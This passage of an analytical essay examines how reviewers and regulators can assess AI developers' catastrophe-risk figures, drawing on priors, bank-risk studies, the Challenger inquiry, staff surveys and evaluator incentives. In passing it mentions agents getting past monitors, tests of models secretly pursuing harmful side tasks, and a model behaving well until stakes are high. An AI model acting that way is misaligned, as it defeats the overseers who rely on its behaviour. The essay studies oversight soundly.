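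There are almost no outcomes to check catastrophe figures against. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the problem as slow feedback on accuracy and a shortage of good proxies for long-run outcomes. Suppose a hundred comparable models each run for a year without a catastrophe. The chance of this is about 90% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, the developer's figure, and about 45% if it is 0.8%, the reviewer's. The clean record therefore favours the developer's figure by a factor of only 2. A factor of 20 would take about 430 such model-years, and by then the early models would no longer be comparable with the latest.

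### Examining a prior

A reviewer can ask where a prior came from even if they can't score it. The hypothetical reviewer started with a prior of 9.3%. If the developer reads the published record the same way, its 0.5% figure implies a prior of about 2.4%.

The developer and reviewer could be using different reference classes, meaning the sets of past cases they treat as similar to the new model. A simple rule from Laplace estimates the chance of a first catastrophe after n safe years as 1/(n + 2). If the developer counts 39 model-years across every large language model it considers relevant, the rule gives 2.4%. If the reviewer counts only the nine model-years of systems that can act on their own for hours, it gives 9.1%. The counts are invented and the rule is crude, but the two sides can use them to discuss which of the other 30 model-years resemble the new model closely enough to count.

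The institute's participants had a similar dispute. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither reference class obviously fits AI, and neither side could show that the other's was wrong.

It helps to check whether a party reasons the same way about other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter objected that this would be special pleading if the group did so only for AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Both points could be right. If a developer bases its low prior on a long safe record, the reviewer should ask whether it would accept the same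 argument from an airline or a chemical plant.

The working paper *Why They Disagree*, from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Sorting the reasons behind a prior in the same way can identify those that don't belong in it. If a developer's low figure depends partly on how much good its model could do, that moral premise belongs in the decision about how much risk to accept, not in the probability.

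A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. One developer might say 0.5% because it has good evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. Another might give the same figure because it finds the idea far-fetched, though it has little evidence either way. New evidence should change the second developer's figure more easily.

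Each side can then say what evidence would change its estimate, and how likely it thinks that evidence is. The median sceptic in 2023 put the chance of the METR finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The finding is therefore 25 times as likely on the concerned view as on the sceptical one, while its absence by the deadline is only about 1.3 times as likely on the sceptical view. A reviewer who expects warning signs should not be surprised if the disagreement persists after several years without one, even though a single clear sign could do much to resolve it.

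The last thing to check is how accurate each group has been on nearer-term questions, and so far neither has much of an advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that they did about equally well overall. Both groups badly misjudged when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

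If a developer's low prior depends on models lacking some ability, and the developer has repeatedly predicted that new abilities would arrive later than they did, the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt that prior. Being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't by itself prove that the developer is wrong about its danger.

### Whether people can rationally start from different priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that people who hold different priors must also disagree about how they came to hold them. Suppose the developer's risk analysts put the risk at 2.4% and trained in consumer software, where companies can usually fix faults after release, while the reviewer puts it at 9.3% and trained in nuclear safety. If they had swapped careers, each would now hold the other's prior. If both accept this, and agree that their careers had nothing to do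 with how dangerous AI is, neither has any reason to treat their own prior as the better guide.

To keep its prior, the developer would have to claim that it formed that prior in a way that tracks the truth and that the reviewer did not. The developer might say that its analysts learned from building the models. That may be true, but the developer is then making a claim about experience, which the reviewer can question.

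Many philosophers and statisticians would reject the demand. On the subjective view of probability, rationality requires each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to change properly with evidence, but it does not require particular starting probabilities. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* likewise calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Hanson's argument doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because two people may also start with different beliefs about where priors come from, and they need not agree about that either.

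The objection seems right about the developer's rationality, since a developer can put the risk at 0.1% without making a mistake. But a regulator or board deciding whether other people should bear a risk needs more than a consistent set of beliefs. A developer that can't explain its prior has given them no reason to adopt it, and neither has a reviewer who can't explain theirs.

### Reporting a range

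When a dispute about priors can't be settled, the reviewer can show what the evidence implies under each prior. Statisticians do this in medicine. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, proposed analysing a trial under a sceptical prior, which gives a low probability that the treatment works, and an enthusiastic one. If the results would convince even someone who holds the sceptical prior, the trial can stop.

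For an AI model, the claim in doubt is that it is safe. A sceptical prior is therefore one that puts the risk high, the opposite of the "sceptics" in the institute's study, and an optimistic prior puts it low. In the invented case, the reviewer can combine each side's starting point on the published record with each side's reading of the private tests:

| Starting point | Tests divide the odds by 2.5 | Tests divide the odds by 5 |
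|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Optimistic, 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Now suppose a regulator would allow the model's release only if the risk is below 1%. Every figure in the table is below that, so the remaining gap doesn't affect the decision and the two sides can stop arguing. Before they do, the reviewer should check the highest figure, 0.8%, for noise. If it is the middle of the estimates the reviewer would give on different days, and these typically vary by a factor of 1.5, about 29% of them would be above 1%.

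If the limit is 0.3% instead, both figures in the sceptical row fail and both in the optimistic row pass, so the decision does change across the range. Settling the dispute about the tests would not help, because the decision depends on the starting point under either reading. The reviewer can report this and say which model-years or other assumptions produce the difference.

The priors at each end of the range need some justification, because a range that included every figure somebody holds would make almost any decision look uncertain. One of the institute's sceptics, for example, put the risk at 0.0000001%.

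Replacing the range with an average can give a different result depending on the method. The ordinary average of the reviewer's 0.8% and the developer's 0.1% is 0.45%, which is above the 0.3% limit. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives 0.28%, which is below it. A regulator who is unsure which side is right should take an ordinary weighted average, with weights based on how much they trust each side. This average falls below 0.3% only if the developer's figure gets more than 71% of the weight, and the reviewer can ask the regulator to justify that weight.

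## Testing for optimism that follows from the developer's incentives

In the invented example, the developer still puts the risk at 0.1% and the reviewer at 0.8% after they exchange all their evidence. The developer has a financial motive for optimism, because a low figure helps justify releasing the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. The reviewer still has to find out whether the developer's figure would have been higher without that motive.

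### Optimists may choose to work for developers

People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it. Suppose half of all AI researchers sincerely put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 0.8%, and the first group is four times as likely to take a job with a developer. That group will then make up 80% of the developer's staff, and the typical employee will say 0.1% even though nobody has changed their mind to suit an employer. Pessimists may likewise choose to work as reviewers, which would widen the gap further.

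Selection can also make an honest figure too low. Suppose five companies honestly assess the same planned model, the evidence justifies a figure of 1%, and each company's estimate is typically off by a factor of two. If only the company with the lowest estimate goes ahead, the public hears only its figure, which will typically be about 0.45%.

A reviewer can try to separate selection from influence by asking when the developer's analysts formed their views. If they gave low estimates before they joined, the job didn't cause those estimates. If their estimates fell afterwards, incentives may be the reason, but so may the private evidence they saw at work. A better test would compare employees who joined at the same time and saw the same material, but some of whom own more shares and so have more to gain from a release. No developer appears to have published such data.

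Developers also employ people who think AI risk is high. While Mikita Balesni was a safety researcher at OpenAI, he publicly put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. An official figure therefore depends on which employees write it and who approves it, and the reviewer should ask how the developer chose those people.

### Understating a risk and believing a convenient answer

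A developer that privately believes 0.8% and publishes 0.1% is deliberately understating the risk. If motivated reasoning has instead led its analysts to believe 0.1%, they will defend the figure sincerely. Cowen and Hanson think such self-deception is common, and cite a survey in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. A reviewer might catch a lying developer by reading its internal documents, but would find nothing unusual in those of a developer that believes its own figure.

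The physicist Richard Feynman faced this ambiguity in 1986, when he served on the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman suggested that the managers might have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or that they might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

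NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. The engineers' figure was closer, but the record doesn't show whether the managers had believed theirs.

People who understate a risk on purpose may still act on their real estimate of it. A reviewer can therefore compare the developer's published figure with its insurance, its emergency plans and the limits it puts on its own use of the model. Even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify heavy precautions, so they don't prove that a low figure is insincere. Stronger evidence would be a developer taking much heavier precautions with one model than with another when it has published the same figure for both.

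### What studies of banks found

Economists have tested for this kind of optimism most carefully in banking. The international rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of default to calculate their required capital, which is shareholder funding that absorbs losses. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank has to hold against the loan.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 banks gave for the same loans at the same time. Their data covered 14,870 large loans shared among several lenders between 2010 and 2013. On average, the lowest bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and the highest bank's were 69% above it.

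Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with default estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital reached about 1 percentage point.

The link between low capital and low risk estimates could be innocent, since a bank that worries less about risk might hold little capital and sincerely give low estimates. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. It was stronger for large and risky loans, where a bank needs to lower its estimate further or gains more by lowering it, and for loans to private companies, which are harder for outsiders to check. Incompetence would have made the estimates inaccurate, but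 not consistently too low.

This design shows how banks differ from one another but can't show which of them is right. Wide differences can also arise without bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large US banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few were systematically above or below the median.

Two other studies compared banks' estimates with what happened. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied how Germany introduced the rules from 2007. Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years only some default estimates affected capital requirements. For the same firm in the same year, those estimates were 22% to 29% lower than the others. Yet the banks' losses on those loans, and the interest rates they charged, were similar or higher. Behn and colleagues calculated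 that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital on such loans by 76%.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were risky. But when an existing loan came under the new rules, its default estimate did not change significantly. Behn and colleagues therefore think the new incentives made the models themselves less reliable, rather than that bankers went back and lowered the estimates. Similarly, a reviewer could search a developer's records for evidence that somebody lowered the risk figure and find nothing, even if incentives had shaped every modelling choice.

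Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied banks' trading losses, which are frequent enough to test a risk figure within months. Each bank states a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. In 497 quarterly records from 16 banks, the average was 0.54, which looks accurate. But a reviewer who checked only the average would have missed that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the stated figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

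An effect the size of the German one would explain little of the invented gap. Estimates that are 22% to 29% too low are off by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4, which on a logarithmic scale is 12% to 16% of the residual factor of 8.1. The shuttle managers' figure, by contrast, was a thousandth of the engineers'. Optimism may be greater when failures are rare, since banks see many defaults, whereas the Challenger accident happened on only the 25th shuttle flight. If so, AI developers' optimism is likely to be closer to NASA's than to the banks'. Two fields aren't enough to establish this, though, and incentives may not explain the whole shuttle gap.

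### Asking several developers about the same models

A reviewer could adapt the comparison of banks by asking two developers to estimate the risk from both their models:

| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's estimate | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Developer B's estimate | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A developer that was optimistic about AI in general would give both models low figures. In this invented example, each developer's figure for its own model is a quarter of the other developer's figure for that model, which general optimism can't explain.

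If two developers each give their own model a lower risk figure than the other developer gives it, private evidence could explain the difference, because each has run more tests on its own model. The two should therefore exchange evidence and estimate again. A difference could still remain if people join the company they think is safest. The comparison would also miss any optimism that the developers share, for example because both want light regulation. Nobody appears to have published numerical estimates from several developers for the same model.

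### Comparing staff estimates with the official figure

The reviewer could also ask the developer's employees for confidential estimates, but the question has to match the official one. Balesni's figure of more than 10% was about AI killing everyone, so it can't be compared with an official estimate for one model in one year. Even if the questions match, a higher staff figure wouldn't prove that managers had understated the risk. Managers may have seen more evidence, and worried employees may be more likely to answer.

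The nearest public example is an Anthropic survey about a model's ability rather than its risk. For its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none thought so. METR pointed out that this somewhat overstated the result. Three employees had at first said it was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

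METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five respondents, but was very uncertain how much that mattered. The respondents could also have misunderstood the question. Suppose each had a 60% chance of changing their answer after a neutral clarification, and a 95% chance under pressure. All five would then change their answers about 8% of the time without pressure and 77% of the time with it, which makes that result about 10 times as likely under pressure. But suppose there was also an even chance that the wording had misled all five, and that they would then all have changed their answers with or without pressure. The result would be only about 1.6 times as likely under pressure. Without knowing what Anthropic asked the respondents, a reviewer can't tell which calculation is closer to the truth.

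Following up only on positive answers would make the count too low even without pressure. Suppose four of the 16 people really think the model could replace a researcher, and one answer in five is a mistake. On average, 5.6 people will say yes, 2.4 of them by mistake. Questioning everyone who said yes removes those mistakes but misses the 0.8 people who said no by mistake, so the corrected count averages 3.2 instead of four.

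The survey was also too small to show much. Even if all 16 final answers were sincere, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of similar employees answering differently. In its later review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR criticised the wording, sample size and answer options of a survey on model use, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the "very low" rating, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

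In a better survey, an outsider would question a random sample of people from both sides, using the same script and without saying which answer the company needs. The outsider would publish the answers from before and after.

### Thresholds, good news and corrections

If developers adjust their estimates to satisfy a rule, the published figures may cluster just below its limit. Suppose a regulator's limit is 1%, and 12 published figures are close to it. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the limit, the chance of 11 or more falling below it would be about 0.3%.

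The same cluster would appear if developers kept adding safeguards until their models met the limit, which is what the regulator wants them to do. Earlier drafts would help a reviewer tell this from optimism. If the figure fell from 1.3% to 0.9% because the developer added a monitor, the limit worked. But if it fell because someone decided that the existing monitor was better than they had thought, the reviewer should ask what that person had learned.

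Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. A bank whose losses exceed its stated figure five times in a year moves into a category with closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it, probably because they already faced much of the penalty for crossing. AI developers have published too few numerical estimates for either test. The nearest case is Anthropic's private estimate that AI had sped up its research by just under a factor of two, but a single estimate can't show clustering.

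Optimism may also appear in how a developer responds to test results. On the earlier test with the 80% catch rate, a pass should divide the odds by 4.75 and a failure should multiply them by 16. Suppose the developer divides its odds by 4 after a pass but only doubles them after a failure. On a logarithmic scale, that is 89% of the expected adjustment after a pass and 25% of the expected adjustment after a failure.

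The developer may have a good reason to discount a failed test, such as a fault it found in the test. The reviewer should then ask whether anybody looked as hard for faults in the tests that the model passed. Few developers publish the estimates from before and after each result that this check requires. In one public example that runs counter to such optimism, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 after the cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

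A developer's corrections may also tend to go in one direction. Five errors in Anthropic's evidence are now public, and four of them made the risk look smaller. The company didn't know that its biological-weapons filters were off for contractors, gave METR a wrong answer about training pressure, missed an incident in its first search and miscounted the survey response. The fifth error made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported.

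If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least four of five errors would make the risk look smaller about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of optimism. The five are also not a random sample. Reviewers mostly look for understated risks, and a developer can quietly fix a mistake that overstates the risk before it publishes. Even honest staff could produce this pattern if they recheck only alarming results, because they would leave the reassuring mistakes in place. To test this, a reviewer could pick alarming and reassuring results at random and count the errors in each group.

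### The dismissals at OpenAI

Several of these checks depend on employees being willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with the researcher to disappear.

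OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the three had discussed in an open letter. It also said they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

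The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ reports that Balesni denied sharing intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had access to it because of earlier work, and had tried and failed to get the IT department to block that access.

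The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. thezvi writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He accepts, though, that a company can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private.

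The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. Later in October, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research had completed a pilot inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals can make what employees tell a reviewer less informative. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. In the earlier example, ten random interviews had an 11% chance of missing a problem that one employee in five would reveal. If fear silences half of those employees, the chance rises to about 35%, so hearing no complaints should reassure a reviewer less than it would have before the dismissals.

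Departures can also lower the staff's median estimate. Suppose three members of a nine-person team put a risk at 0.1%, three at 1% and three at 10%. The median is 1%. If the three most worried people leave, it falls to 0.55%, although nobody has changed their mind.

A reviewer can protect nervous employees by adding chance to their answers. Each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single yes then reveals what that person thinks. If 240 of 400 employees say yes, about 200 of them do so because their coin landed heads. The other 40 come from the roughly 200 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of the staff would truthfully say yes. The added chance makes this estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 30%.

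### The reviewer's own incentives

The reviewer may also have reasons to favour a high or a low figure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. Unpaid evaluators such as METR still depend on developers for access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, of the kind Accenture has with Anthropic.

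Donations could push the other way. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors worried about AI may prefer to fund evaluators who share their worries. But they may have given more because METR's work had become more useful, so the increase doesn't show that money has influenced its findings.

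A reviewer known for warnings may lose supporters by calling a model safe, and one who is usually calm may lose credibility by suddenly raising an alarm. Events are unlikely to prove either of them wrong. Someone who puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.8% expects a 99.2% chance of a year without one, so even a reviewer who has exaggerated the risk can go on for decades without being contradicted. Reviewers may also copy one another. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators compare banks' estimates, each bank may report what it thinks the others believe, and reviewers who don't want to stand out could do the same.

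The checks on developers can also be applied to reviewers. An outsider could compare a reviewer's ratings of companies that give it generous access with its ratings of companies that don't, or see whether its staff privately hold different views from the ones it publishes. More access also brings more evidence, so a more favorable rating for an open company could be justified. It would help to have a second reviewer who doesn't depend on that company rate it using the same evidence.

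### Scored forecasts, penalties and independent payment

Scoring forecasts gives people a reason to state what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes the risk is 0.8% gets the lowest penalty on average by saying so:

| Stated risk | Penalty if there is no catastrophe | Penalty if there is one | Average penalty if the risk is 0.8% |
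|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.008 | 4.83 | 0.047 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.056 |

But the person who says 0.1% gets the better score in 124 years out of 125, when no catastrophe happens. A manager who expects to change jobs within five years will probably never face a penalty for understating the risk, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to collect one.

Developers and reviewers could instead forecast events that happen more often, such as how many times an agent will get past a monitor in the next six months. Forecasts of trading losses can be checked frequently for the same reason. If a developer repeatedly predicted too few incidents, its record would show that it tends to be optimistic. But a good record on small incidents may be weak evidence that a developer can forecast catastrophes, especially if a dangerous model would behave well until the stakes were high.

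Penalties deter false statements only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose understating a risk lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $1 billion, and the understatement has a 5% chance of being detected. The penalty would have to be more than $20 billion. With rare catastrophes, the chance of detection may be far lower, and the developer may be unable to pay.

Regulators raise a bank's capital requirement after too many breaches, but Begley and colleagues point out that this penalty comes later. A bank that is short of capital today may accept the risk of a higher requirement next year, when it may find capital easier to raise. A developer racing to release a model before its competitors could likewise accept the risk of a later penalty.

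It makes more sense to penalise false statements of fact than low probabilities. Long before any catastrophe, a regulator can check whether a developer ran a test, left out a failure or kept its safeguards on. Punishing developers because their probabilities later looked wrong would also punish honest mistakes, and might encourage them to publish only vague ratings. Penalties for false statements would not stop motivated reasoning, though, since a developer can report every result accurately and still convince itself that the results support a risk figure of 0.1%.

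Paying evaluators from a common fund or from taxes would give them one less reason to please developers. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license independent organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on the companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 includes such organisations, and California has passed two laws on them.

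However, a government that relies on AI for economic growth may also prefer reassuring reports, and public funding doesn't give an evaluator access to a model. There are also too few catastrophes to check whether independently paid evaluators give more accurate figures. A funder could instead run a smaller test by asking a developer to leave a filter off in a copy of its system, without telling the evaluators, and seeing whether they find the fault and publish it.
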